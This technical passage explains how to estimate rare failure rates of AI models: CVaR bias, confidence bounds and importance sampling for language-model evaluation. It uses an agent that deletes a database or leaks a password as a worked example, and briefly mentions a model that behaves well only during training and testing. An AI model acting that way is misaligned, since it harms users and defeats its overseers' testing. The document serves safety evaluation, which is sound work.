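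We can check this with the ten losses used earlier (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 60, with $\alpha$ = 20%). At $t = 8$, only the 60 exceeds the threshold, by 52, so the average excess is 5.2 and $g = 8 + 5.2/0.2 = 34$. The value of $g$ is also 34 at $t = 7$ and everywhere between 7 and 8, which is why either number could serve as the VaR. At $t = 0$, $g$ is 41.

The plug-in CVaR replaces the expectation with the sample average. With $k$ now the whole-number part of $\alpha n$, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the result in closed form:

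$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\Big[\,L_{(n)} + L_{(n-1)} + \dots + L_{(n-k+1)} + (\alpha n - k)\,L_{(n-k)}\Big].$$

The sample tail average is the mean of the $\alpha n$ largest losses, with a fractional weight on the last one if $\alpha n$ isn't whole. If $\alpha n$ is 1 or less, the estimate is the largest loss in the sample.

Small changes to this formula matter when the tail contains few losses. *Non-asymptotic bounds for stochastic optimization with biased noisy gradient oracles* (Bhavsar and Prashanth, 2020) estimates CVaR by adding up every loss at or above the estimated VaR and dividing by $\alpha n$. The estimated VaR is itself one of the losses, so when $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the sum includes $\alpha n + 1$ losses. For 100 exponential losses at $\alpha$ = 1%, this estimator adds the two largest losses and divides by one, which gives 9.37 on average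 when the true CVaR is 5.61.

*SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms of language models, compares models mainly by CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. It uses the definition of CVaR for continuous losses. On the ten-loss list, that definition averages 7, 8 and 60 and gives 25 instead of 34. With thousands of prompts, the difference would be slight. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to discrete distributions, which include every finite sample.

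### Why the plug-in CVaR is too low on average

Let $g_n(t)$ be the sample version of $g(t)$:

$$g_n(t) = t + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n (L_i - t)_+.$$

For any threshold fixed in advance, $g_n(t)$ is a plain average of independent terms, so its expectation is exactly $g(t)$. Let $t^*$ be the true VaR. In every sample, the minimum of $g_n$ is at most its value at $t^*$. Taking expectations of both sides gives

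$$E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] = E\Big[\min_t g_n(t)\Big] \;\le\; E\big[g_n(t^*)\big] = g(t^*) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

The proof assumes only independent rollouts and a finite CVaR. It suggests that the CVaR estimate is biased because we choose the threshold that minimizes the estimate on the same losses we then average. Bhavsar and Prashanth instead attribute this bias to the bias of the VaR estimate inside it. If we knew the true VaR, we could put it into $g_n$ and get an unbiased estimate.

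Taking the threshold from a separate set of rollouts makes the estimate too high on average instead of too low, because the expected estimate is then the average of $g$ over imperfect thresholds, and $g$ is never below its minimum. In the exponential example, using the largest loss from a separate set of 100 rollouts as the threshold gives an average estimate of 6.18. The true value lies between the two estimates on average, though not in every test.

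The bias also shows in which losses enter the average. With 100 rollouts and $\alpha$ = 1%, only the largest loss counts. A loss at the 99.5th percentile belongs to the worst 1% but is the largest of 100 only 61% of the time, while a loss at the 98th percentile, which doesn't belong there, is the largest 14% of the time. The true CVaR gives weight only to losses above the 99th percentile, so the plug-in estimate on average shifts some of that weight to smaller losses. With 1,000 rollouts, the estimate averages the ten largest losses, and it includes losses at these two percentiles about 97% and 0.5% of the time.

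### How large the bias is

Levy and colleagues turn this shifting of weight into bounds. For losses between 0 and $B$,

$$0 \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - E\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] \;\le\; B\,\min\left\{\frac{3}{\sqrt{\alpha n}},\, 1\right\}.$$

If the slope of the quantile function also never exceeds $G$, the bias is at most $G/(n+1)$ for every $\alpha$. These are theorems about independent sampling, so they remain valid as models change.

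The first bound has the right order for binary losses. Suppose a failure has probability $p$ and loss 1, and any other outcome has loss 0. The true CVaR is then $\min(p/\alpha, 1)$, and the plug-in estimate from $n$ rollouts with $K$ failures is $\min(K/(\alpha n), 1)$. If $p = \alpha = 0.01$, the true CVaR is 1. Samples with fewer failures than expected give estimates below 1, but samples with more can't give estimates above 1, so the estimate is too low on average. With 100 rollouts, the estimate is 1 if there is any failure and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

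For exponential losses, the expected order statistics are sums of reciprocals. When $\alpha n$ is a whole number, the expected value of the estimated tail average is $H_n - H_{\alpha n} + 1$, where $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. The true tail average is $\ln(1/\alpha) + 1$. The table gives the expected estimates at $\alpha$ = 1%.

| Rollouts | Expected number in the worst 1% | Binary losses (true CVaR 1) | Exponential losses (true CVaR 5.61) |
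|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.88 | 5.56 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.96 | 5.60 |

The binary bias is about $0.4/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rollouts. The upper bound shrinks at the same rate, but its constant is more than seven times as large. The exponential bias is about $1/(2\alpha n)$ and shrinks much faster. The exponential distribution's quantile function gets ever steeper near the top, so the bound $G/(n+1)$ doesn't strictly apply, but Levy and colleagues note that the slope that matters for CVaR is the one near the cutoff, which is $1/\alpha$ here.

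The binary example is close to the worst case because $p$ sits exactly at $\alpha$. If $p$ were half of $\alpha$, the true CVaR would be 0.5, and 1,000 rollouts would give 0.498 on average. The estimate would then be a rescaled failure count, and naive counts are unbiased. The true CVaR is 1 for every model whose $p$ exceeds $\alpha$, so it can't be used to compare those models.

If one rollout in a million fails and $\alpha$ is also one in a million, the true CVaR is 1, and estimates from 10,000 rollouts average only 0.01. Raising $\alpha$ to 1% removes nearly all of the bias, but almost every test still gives an estimate of zero.

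In a single test, random error usually matters more than bias. With 1,000 exponential losses, the bias is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.44. But training on many small batches averages out the random error and not the bias, so the gradients are biased too.

The *bootstrap* is a standard way to try to correct this bias. It draws new samples of size $n$ from the observed losses, with replacement, measures how far their plug-in estimates fall below the original one, and adds that gap to the original estimate. According to *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024), bootstrap estimates still tend to be too low because the sample lacks extreme cases. In the binary example with 100 rollouts, the correction raises the average estimate from 0.63 to 0.80. It cannot correct the 37% of samples with no failures, since resampling zeros only gives zeros. For 100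 exponential losses, it works well on average, raising the estimate from 5.19 to 5.64, slightly above the true value.

### Heavy tails

Money lost or records deleted can have a heavy tail, unlike a judge's score, which is bounded between 0 and 1. The next table uses losses of at least 1 with $P(L > x) = x^{-1/\xi}$, where the *tail index* $\xi$ is larger for heavier tails. It compares plug-in estimates from 100 rollouts at $\alpha$ = 1%, where the estimate is the largest of the 100 losses.

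| Losses | True CVaR | Average estimate | Median estimate | Tests that come out too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.61 | 5.19 | 4.98 | 69% |
| Power law, $\xi = 1/2$ | 20 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 78% |
| Power law, $\xi = 3/4$ | 126 | 115 | 42 | 85% |

For the heaviest tail, the average estimate is only 9% too low, but that is because a few enormous estimates raise the average. A typical test gives a third of the true value, so a developer who runs one test will probably get an estimate that is much more than 9% too low.

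When $\xi \ge 1/2$, the losses and the estimator both have infinite variance. A standard error calculated from the sample is always finite, so it understates the uncertainty. When $\xi \ge 1$, the mean is infinite, and so is CVaR at every $\alpha$, as *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) points out for expected shortfall. The plug-in estimate is still finite for every sample, but it keeps growing as rollouts accumulate. Capping the loss makes CVaR finite again, but it then no longer distinguishes between disasters above the cap.

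Even when the variance is finite, the obvious standard error is too small. It treats the estimated VaR as known and uses only the spread of the losses beyond it. For large samples the variance is closer to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(L \mid L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n},$$

where the second term comes from having to estimate the threshold. For exponential losses the two terms are nearly equal, so the true standard error is about 1.4 times the obvious one.

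Heavy tails affect VaR less than expected shortfall (CVaR) because VaR does not depend on how far the largest losses extend. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2020) reports simulations in which plug-in estimates understate risk in small samples and expected shortfall needs a much larger correction than VaR at the same level. Troop and Godin (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, fit a curve to the losses above a high threshold because too few losses lie beyond VaR for simple averaging to work.

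### Confidence bounds

The beta distribution gives an upper confidence bound on VaR without any assumption about the shape of the losses. The $m$-th largest loss is at least as large as VaR whenever $m$ or more losses exceed VaR, and for continuous losses the number exceeding VaR is binomial with parameters $n$ and $\alpha$. With 1,000 rollouts and $\alpha$ = 1%, the fifth largest loss is a valid 95% upper bound. With fewer than 299 rollouts, even the largest loss is not a valid bound, because the chance that no loss exceeds VaR is above 5%. When $\alpha$ is one in a million, the minimum is about three million rollouts, which is also the number needed to bound a failure rate at one in a million.

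An upper bound on CVaR also needs a known maximum loss $b$, because without one, a disaster too rare to appear in the sample could be arbitrarily bad. When Thomas and Learned-Miller published a widely used upper bound in 2019, they stated that it did not depend on $b$. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this statement. The bound depends on $b$ but not on the smallest possible loss.

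Their method starts from the *DKW inequality*, which limits how far the observed distribution can differ from the true one at any point. With 95% confidence, the true probability of exceeding any given loss is at most the observed share plus $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$. They get the upper bound by assuming the worst case, in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rollouts have the maximum loss $b$. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) recovers the same bound and extends it to samples from a different distribution, if the two distributions differ by at most a known amount.

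For 10,000 rollouts, $\varepsilon$ is 1.2%. At $\alpha$ = 1%, the assumed disasters fill the whole tail, so the bound is just $b$, which was already known. The bound falls below $b$ only after about 15,000 rollouts. For a single system, *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a simpler version that adds $\varepsilon/\alpha$ to the plug-in estimate. With 10,000 rollouts and $\alpha$ = 1%, this adds 1.22, which is more than the estimate's maximum value of 1.

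These bounds are weak because they allow the same error everywhere, although the extreme order statistics of a uniform sample vary much less than the middle ones. With 10,000 rollouts, the percentile of the median loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that of the largest loss only 0.01. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula turns this into a much better bound. Let $M$ be the largest observed loss. By the rule of three, with 95% confidence at most a fraction $3/n$ of uses have a loss above $M$. Setting $t = M$ in $g$ gives

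$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; M + \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[(L-M)_+\big] \;\le\; M + \frac{3}{\alpha n}\,(b - M).$$

If no loss in 10,000 rollouts exceeds 0.2 and the largest possible loss is $M = 1$, then CVaR at 1% is at most 0.224 with about 95% confidence. The bound is crude when $M$ is large because it treats every loss above 0.2 as if it equaled $M$.

*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) uses the beta distributions of all the order statistics together. Its Berk-Jones bound compares each one with its own beta distribution, which makes it tighter in the tails than the DKW inequality. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) describes truncated versions that use only the order statistics relevant to the chosen tail, so small losses don't use up any of the permitted error.

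Another approach makes the margin depend on CVaR itself. For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound in which the true CVaR replaces the full range of the loss under the square root, which helps most when CVaR is small. For binary losses, these bounds are unnecessary because dividing the exact binomial upper bound on $p$ by $\alpha$ gives an upper bound on CVaR. After 10,000 rollouts without a failure, that bound is 0.03.

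*READY or Not* (2026), a procedure for approving AI agents for business use, requires the upper confidence bound on CVaR, rather than the estimate, to be within the permitted limit. The developer must commit to the agent, the loss function, $\alpha$ and the limit before looking at the results. The report must also include the effective number of observations in the tail, because readers can't tell from the estimate alone that a 1% CVaR from 500 rollouts is the average of only five losses.

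### Putting rollouts where the tail is uncertain

Complete rollouts waste effort if most of them never reach the step where things go wrong. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers systems that an evaluator can restart from any point. One example is a language model that answers a question and then reviews its answer several times. The evaluator can write a review prompt containing any answer and confidence level and sample the model's response without running the earlier steps.

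They give each such prompt a score $\sigma_g$, the standard deviation of the effect that one sampled response has on the final CVaR estimate. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula makes this effect computable. If the threshold stays fixed at VaR, an error in CVaR is just an error in the expected excess loss, divided by $\alpha$. The method traces that error back through the steps and adds up the effects wherever the same prompt can recur. With $n_g$ responses to prompt $g$ and $N$ in total, the variance of the estimate is approximately

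$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g}, \qquad \text{which is smallest when } n_g = N\,\frac{\sigma_g}{\sum_h \sigma_h}.$$

If ten prompts occur equally often but only one can lead to a loss in the tail, that prompt should get nearly all the samples. Dividing the samples equally would make the estimate's variance ten times as large. Prompts can be equally frequent and have immediate results with the same mean and variance, yet differ this much in their effect on CVaR.

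The scores are unknown, so the method estimates them from a pilot. In CliffWalking, a simulated grid world with a dangerous edge, its mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete rollouts with the same number of simulated steps, and 41% lower than that of allocating samples by how often each state occurred. But the pilot can miss the rare response that matters, and the method then gives too few samples to the prompt that needs more. On repeated reviews of multiple-choice answers, this made the method worse than equal allocation for two of six language models, by factors of 1.38 and 1.77.

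Averaging the allocation with one based on how often each prompt occurs fixed those cases. Across the six models, the error fell to between 5.6% and 9.3% of the error from equal allocation. The averaged allocation still can't protect a prompt that is both rarely reached and harmless in the pilot. The theory also assumes a fixed system and a growing budget, and its guarantee doesn't hold uniformly as failures become rarer. The language-model experiments sampled from stored response distributions, which let the researchers calculate the true CVaR but left out the expense of live model calls.

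Bourigault and colleagues also prove that graded severity isn't always enough to make CVaR informative. Suppose harmless rollouts have loss 0 and failures have various positive losses. If failures of all kinds together are rarer than $\alpha$, the argument that gave $p/\alpha$ for binary losses now gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{E[L]}{\alpha}.$$

CVaR then ranks models exactly as the mean loss does, so the same allocation is best for both. In reviews of financial calculations, where errors were often this rare, allocating by influence on the mean did at least as well as allocating by influence on the tail in all 16 settings. Allocating by influence on the tail did better in 23 of 24 settings with more frequent errors and a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The researchers suggest comparing the two allocations in the pilot and using the simpler one when they nearly agree. This rule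 chose the better or an equally good method in 141 of 148 cases.

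## How importance sampling works and how it misleads

Bourigault and colleagues' method changes how often each step is sampled, but the system itself still generates every response, so a response that occurs once in a million draws stays that rare. *Importance sampling* instead draws rollouts from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are common, and then weights each failure to correct for the change. Physicists first used it in 1950 to estimate how often nuclear particles get through a shield (Elvira and Martino, *Advances in Importance Sampling*, 2021).

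### The estimator

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the model produces rollout $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the proposal does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if $y$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The *importance weight* is $w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)$, and the estimate from $n$ draws from the proposal is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(y_i)\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the proposal makes every failure 10,000 times as likely as the model does, so that failures rise from $10^{-5}$ of rollouts to 10%. Each failure then has a weight of $10^{-4}$. A run of 1,000 draws contains about 100 failures and gives an estimate of about $10^{-5}$, with a relative standard error of 9.5%. Naive sampling needs more than ten million rollouts to reach the same relative error.

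To see that the estimator is unbiased, take the expectation of one term under the proposal:

$$E_Q[w(y)h(y)] = \sum_{y:\,Q(y)>0} Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,h(y) = \sum_{y:\,Q(y)>0} P(y)\,h(y) = p.$$

The last step holds only if the proposal gives positive probability to every failure the model can produce, which is called the *support condition*. The proposal may leave out harmless rollouts, but if it leaves out a failure, the estimate is too low on average by that failure's probability. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can violate this condition.

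In some applications, practitioners know $P$ only up to a constant factor, so they divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This *self-normalized* estimator is biased, but the bias vanishes as $n$ grows. The proposal must then cover harmless rollouts too, because if it produced only failures, the estimate would be 1 whatever the true rate.

### The ideal proposal

The variance of a single term is

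$$\sum_{y} \frac{P(y)^2 h(y)}{Q(y)} - p^2,$$

and one proposal makes it zero: $Q^*(y) = P(y)h(y)/p$, which is the original distribution restricted to the failures. Under $Q^*$ every draw is a failure with weight exactly $p$, so a single draw gives the right answer.

But those weights contain $p$, the number we are trying to find. Sampling from $Q^*$ is also hard. The obvious way is to sample from the model and keep only the failures, which takes $1/p$ rollouts on average for each failure kept.

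The ideal changes if a developer can choose the prompts but has to let the model answer them as usual. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, solve this problem for simulators with random outcomes, such as those engineers use to test wind turbines. In terms of prompt risk $r(x)$, the best proposal samples prompts in proportion to $P(x)\sqrt{r(x)}$, and the variance that remains is

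$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\big(E\sqrt{r(x)}\,\big)^2 - p^2\Big).$$

The remaining variance differs between the two models with a failure rate of one in a million. It is zero for the model that always fails on one prompt in a million. For the model with a risk of $10^{-6}$ on every prompt, it equals the variance of naive sampling, so no choice of prompts reduces it. That requires changing how the model generates its outputs.

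### How many draws a proposal needs

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the ideal distribution to the proposal measures how far apart they are. It is the average log ratio of their probabilities over failures as the model would produce them:

$$D = E_{y\sim Q^*}\!\left[\ln\frac{Q^*(y)}{Q(y)}\right].$$

The unit is the *nat*, because the logarithm is natural. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that an estimate close to $p$ in relative terms takes about $e^D$ draws. With $n = e^{D+t}$ draws, the average relative error is at most

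$$e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\big(\ln (Q^*/Q) > D + t/2\big)},$$

and with only $n = e^{D-t}$ draws, the chance that the estimate reaches even half of $p$ is at most

$$e^{-t/2} + 2\Pr\big(\ln (Q^*/Q) \le D - t/2\big).$$

Both probabilities are over draws from $Q^*$. When the log ratio is similar for nearly all failures, they are small, so the threshold is sharp on a log scale.

The theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the required sample size. Reducing $e^{-t/4}$ to 10% would require $n$ to be 10,000 times $e^D$, and Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the theorem still applies when the estimator has infinite variance, because averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces the influence of rare, very large weights. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) derives the same sample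 size and also analyses smaller samples.

We can check this with naive sampling, where the proposal $Q$ is $P$ itself. Then $Q^*/Q$ is $1/p$ for every failure, so $D$ is $\ln(1/p)$ and $e^D$ is $1/p$, which is the number of rollouts that contain one failure on average.

A good proposal can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, so naive sampling would need about $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ repetitions. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, $e^D$ is about 5, and 500 repetitions give a relative error of 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example but print sample sizes of about $10^{45}$ and $10^{28}$. Those figures can't be right, since exactly 90 heads has probability $\binom{100}{90}/2^{100} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-17}$.

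Longer outputs need more draws because the log ratio for a rollout is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, which makes $D$ the sum of the average divergences at each position. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token is small. It is about the gap between an ideal distribution that chooses evenly between two tokens and a proposal that splits them 65 to 35. Over 200 tokens, this adds up to 10 nats, which requires about 22,000 draws, and over 400 tokens it reaches 20 nats, which requires 485 million.

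For naive sampling, $D$ depends only on $p$, so at $p = 10^{-6}$ it is 13.8 nats for an output of any length. A proposal that is off by 0.05 nats per token therefore needs more draws than naive sampling once the output exceeds about 276 tokens.

### Unbiased, but too low in nearly every run

Suppose an agent has two kinds of failure. It deletes a database (kind A) with probability $10^{-5}$ and leaks a password (kind B) with probability $10^{-4}$, so the failure rate is $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. A developer who considered only deletions builds a proposal that produces a deletion in 10% of draws and a leak in one draw in a million. Each deletion has a weight of $10^{-4}$, and each leak has a weight of 100. The table shows what happens with 1,000 draws.

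| Leaks in the run | Share of runs | Estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | about $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| One | 0.1% | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The average over all runs is correct, because $0.999 \times 10^{-5} + 0.001 \times 0.1 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-4}$. But almost every run gives an eleventh of the true rate with an error bar of less than 10%, and the rare exceptions give about 900 times the true rate. The estimator's true standard error is $3.2 \times 10^{-3}$, more than 3,000 times the standard error calculated from a typical run.

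Taking more draws makes this problem worse at first. With 100,000 draws, 90% of runs still miss the leaks, but their reported error has shrunk to about 1%. The value of $e^D$ for this proposal is about 260,000, which underestimates the draws needed because the log ratio is so different for deletions and leaks. A leak takes a million draws on average to appear. The corresponding figure for naive sampling is $1/p$, or about 9,100 rollouts, so the developer would have done better without the proposal.

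Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this can happen in a simple system. A standard normal variable $X$ counts as a failure if it is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on $\gamma$. Unless the number of draws is enormous, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone, and the relative error calculated from the sample is also small. With $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 0.9$, the true probability is six times the usual estimate, and a draw has about a $10^{-14}$ chance of landing in the lower region. Arief and colleagues warn that methods that automatically search for a proposal run the same risk if they miss part of the failure region.

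Missing a kind of failure is harmless if that kind is rare enough. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* estimates how often random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. A week of computing found 100 regions where failures concentrate, but not all of them. A proposal centred on the single most likely failure gave nearly the same estimates as proposals covering 20 or 40 regions. Its estimates also agreed with those from ten million naive simulations wherever the simulations produced enough failures to compare. Its error bars were somewhat too narrow. At three of four noise levels, nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value about 88% of the time.

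The omission does matter in other examples from the same paper. For a random walk that could fail in either of two equally likely directions, a proposal aimed at one direction gave about half the correct probability, again with narrow intervals. In another example, 1,000 draws almost surely give an estimate 46% too low. The paper calls this error arguably acceptable because the order of magnitude is right. That is reasonable if the proposal covers the most likely failure, and the researchers could compute that failure for their small network. Nobody has a comparable way to find the most likely failure of a language model, and in the agent example the missed kind of failure is ten times as common as the kind the developer found.

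### What the weights can reveal

Since $D$ depends on the unknown ideal distribution, practitioners usually judge a run by its weights. The *effective sample size* is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is $n$ if all weights are equal and 1 if a single weight accounts for everything. Elvira and Martino note that a low value is a symptom of trouble, but that a high one doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Naive sampling gives every rollout a weight of 1, so 10,000 rollouts without a failure have an effective sample size of 10,000. For a failure rate, it is more informative to include only the weights of the failures.

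Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the estimated variance is unsound in principle as a test of convergence. For any tolerance, there is a fixed number of draws within which any proposal, however bad, will probably pass the test. The number in their proof is enormous, so the theorem doesn't show how often the test fails in practice. They prefer to use the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated runs, and suggest 1% as a possible threshold. In their example with 100 coin tosses, this share showed that small samples were inadequate, while the estimated standard error was misleading.

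The weights of all rollouts should also average 1, which follows from setting $h(y) = 1$ everywhere in the proof of unbiasedness. The next table applies these checks to a typical run of the agent example, assuming all harmless rollouts have the same weight, about 1.11.

| Check | All 1,000 draws | The 100 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | about 900 | 100 |
| Largest weight's share | 0.1% | 1% |
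| Average weight | 1.00 | $10^{-4}$ |

These results show no sign of a problem, because missing the leaks lowers the overall average weight by only $10^{-4}$, while its random error is about 0.01. Reducing the random error to $10^{-4}$ would take eleven million draws, and the leaks would appear in a sample that large.

*Pareto smoothing* deals with weights that vary so much that a few of them dominate. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the largest weights, 95 of them in a run of 1,000, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails. They replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, capped at the largest weight observed. The fitted tail index $\xi$ serves as a diagnostic:

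- Below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual error formulas apply.
- Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite but the smoothed estimate is still useful.
- Above 0.7, convergence is too slow to be practical and the error estimates are unreliable.

This check catches many bad proposals. For example, if the original distribution is exponential with mean 1 and the proposal is exponential with mean 1/3, the weights have $\xi = 2/3$, and the unsmoothed estimate of the total probability still makes large jumps after 100,000 draws.

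For rare failures, a developer should fit the failures' weights separately. When the quantity of interest, $h$, can be zero, Vehtari and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by $\sqrt{1+h^2}$. If $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this increases a failure's weight by only 41%, and the largest weights in the agent example would still all belong to harmless rollouts.

Reducing large weights also tends to lower the estimate. An older method, which Vehtari and colleagues compare with their own, caps each weight at $\sqrt{n}$ times the average weight. One run in a thousand draws a leak, and the cap cuts that leak's weight from 100 to about 35. The average estimate over all runs is then $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$, less than half the true rate.

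Diagnostics based on the weights can also look fine when the assumed original distribution is wrong. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (Aditri, 2026) estimates value at risk at the 99.5% confidence level (the loss that is exceeded 0.5% of the time). Its weights assume normally distributed returns, but the simulated returns have heavier tails. The estimates were 17% too low for the heaviest tail and 10% for the lightest. In both cases, the effective sample size was 91 and the largest weight's share was 8.1%.

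No calculation on the sampled rollouts can reveal the missing leaks. If the password were a decoy, leaking it would be harmless and the true failure rate would be $10^{-5}$. Only the judge's labels for leaks would change, while the model, the proposal and all the weights would stay the same. The 99.9% of runs that contain no leak would therefore give identical data, and identical values for every diagnostic, in both situations. A check that raises an alarm in 5% of runs when leaks are harmless can thus raise one in at most 5.1% of runs when leaks are failures.

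### Mixing in the original distribution

A *defensive mixture* changes the sampling itself. It draws a fraction $\lambda$ of rollouts from the original model and the rest from the proposal, and weights every rollout by the mixture:

$$w(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\lambda P(y) + (1-\lambda)Q(y)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The bound holds because the denominator is at least $\lambda P(y)$. The bound also limits the variance. The expected square of one term is $E_P[w(y)h(y)]$, which is at most $p/\lambda$, so the variance of the estimate is at most $p/(\lambda n)$. For rare failures, this is essentially the variance of naive sampling with $\lambda n$ rollouts, so the mixture can never do much worse than its naive part alone.

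Elvira and Martino recommend putting the whole mixture in the denominator of each importance weight, even when we know which distribution produced each rollout. With a fixed number of draws from each distribution, the resulting estimate never has higher variance than one that uses only the distribution each rollout came from. Here, the simpler weighting would still give a leak in a rollout drawn from the proposal a weight of 100.

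With $\lambda$ = 50%, a leak's weight falls from 100 to about 2, so a run of 1,000 draws that includes a leak gives an estimate about 18 times too high instead of 900. But 95% of runs still contain no leak and give an estimate of about $10^{-5}$. Getting a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak requires about 59,000 draws from the mixture, compared with three million from the original proposal and 30,000 from the model.

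The naive part does allow an upper bound. If the developer decides in advance to estimate deletions by importance sampling, and $m$ rollouts from the model contain no other failure, the rule of three bounds the rate of all other failures at $3/m$. With 500 such rollouts, the bound is 0.6%. Importance sampling does not reduce the number of rollouts from the model needed to lower this bound.

A lower bound is much easier to get. The estimate is never negative and its mean is the failure rate $p$, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $20p$ at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid 95% lower bound on $p$ for any proposal, even one that misses most kinds of failure.

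A better upper bound requires an assumption about where failures can be. Arief and colleagues assume that making a failing scenario more extreme in any respect never makes it safe. Every scenario milder than a known safe one is then also safe, so failures can lie only in the remaining region. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all possible failures and estimate that region's probability by importance sampling, which gives an upper bound on $p$. The assumption is plausible for some driving tests, where a scenario might consist of how hard the car ahead brakes at each moment, but text has no obvious ordering from mild to extreme.

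## Importance sampling applied to language models

One advantage of applying importance sampling to language models is that the importance weights are exact. Anyone who has a model's parameters can compute the probability of any output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and can do the same for the proposal. It is difficult to find a proposal that makes failures common without missing some of them. Researchers have tried several ways to build such a proposal, mostly on events whose true rates they could find by other means.

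### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of work with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimate the probability that a model's most likely next token is a particular target when the prompt is drawn at random from a formally specified distribution. ARC, where they did the work, hopes that such estimates could help prevent worst-case behaviour, including that of a model that behaves well only during training and testing.

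Wu and Hilton tested small transformers with one, two or four layers on eight prompt distributions. To find the true rates, they ran $2^{32}$ prompts, about 4.3 billion, in each setting. They chose up to 256 target tokens per setting with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. At the bottom of that range, 4.3 billion prompts produce only about four hits, so even the "true" rate has a relative error of almost 50%. Each method had 65,536 model calls, with which naive sampling would average less than one hit on even the most common of these tokens.

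They compared two ways to build a proposal. The simpler one uses gradients to find which tokens in the prompt push the model towards the target, and makes those tokens more likely at each position independently. The other, *Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling*, can also find combinations of tokens that jointly push the model towards the target. It starts from a random prompt and repeatedly proposes a small edit, which it accepts or rejects so that it visits prompts in proportion to $P(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$. The score $s(x)$ measures how strongly the model favours the target on prompt $x$, and a lower temperature $T$ concentrates the search on high-scoring prompts.

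The alternative to importance sampling was *activation extrapolation*. It runs ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to the scores the model gives each token, and uses that distribution to calculate how often the target token would score highest. It works without finding a prompt that produces the target.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

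which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. It punishes underestimates more, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table gives the average losses on the four-layer model. Its last two columns translate each loss into the size of a single error that would produce it.

| Method | Average loss | Equivalent overestimate | Equivalent underestimate |
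|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.62 | 36 times | 5.3 times |
| Better of the two extrapolation methods | 2.16 | 23 times | 4.7 times |
| Independent positions | 1.92 | 17 times | 4.4 times |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 1.48 | 11 times | 3.8 times |

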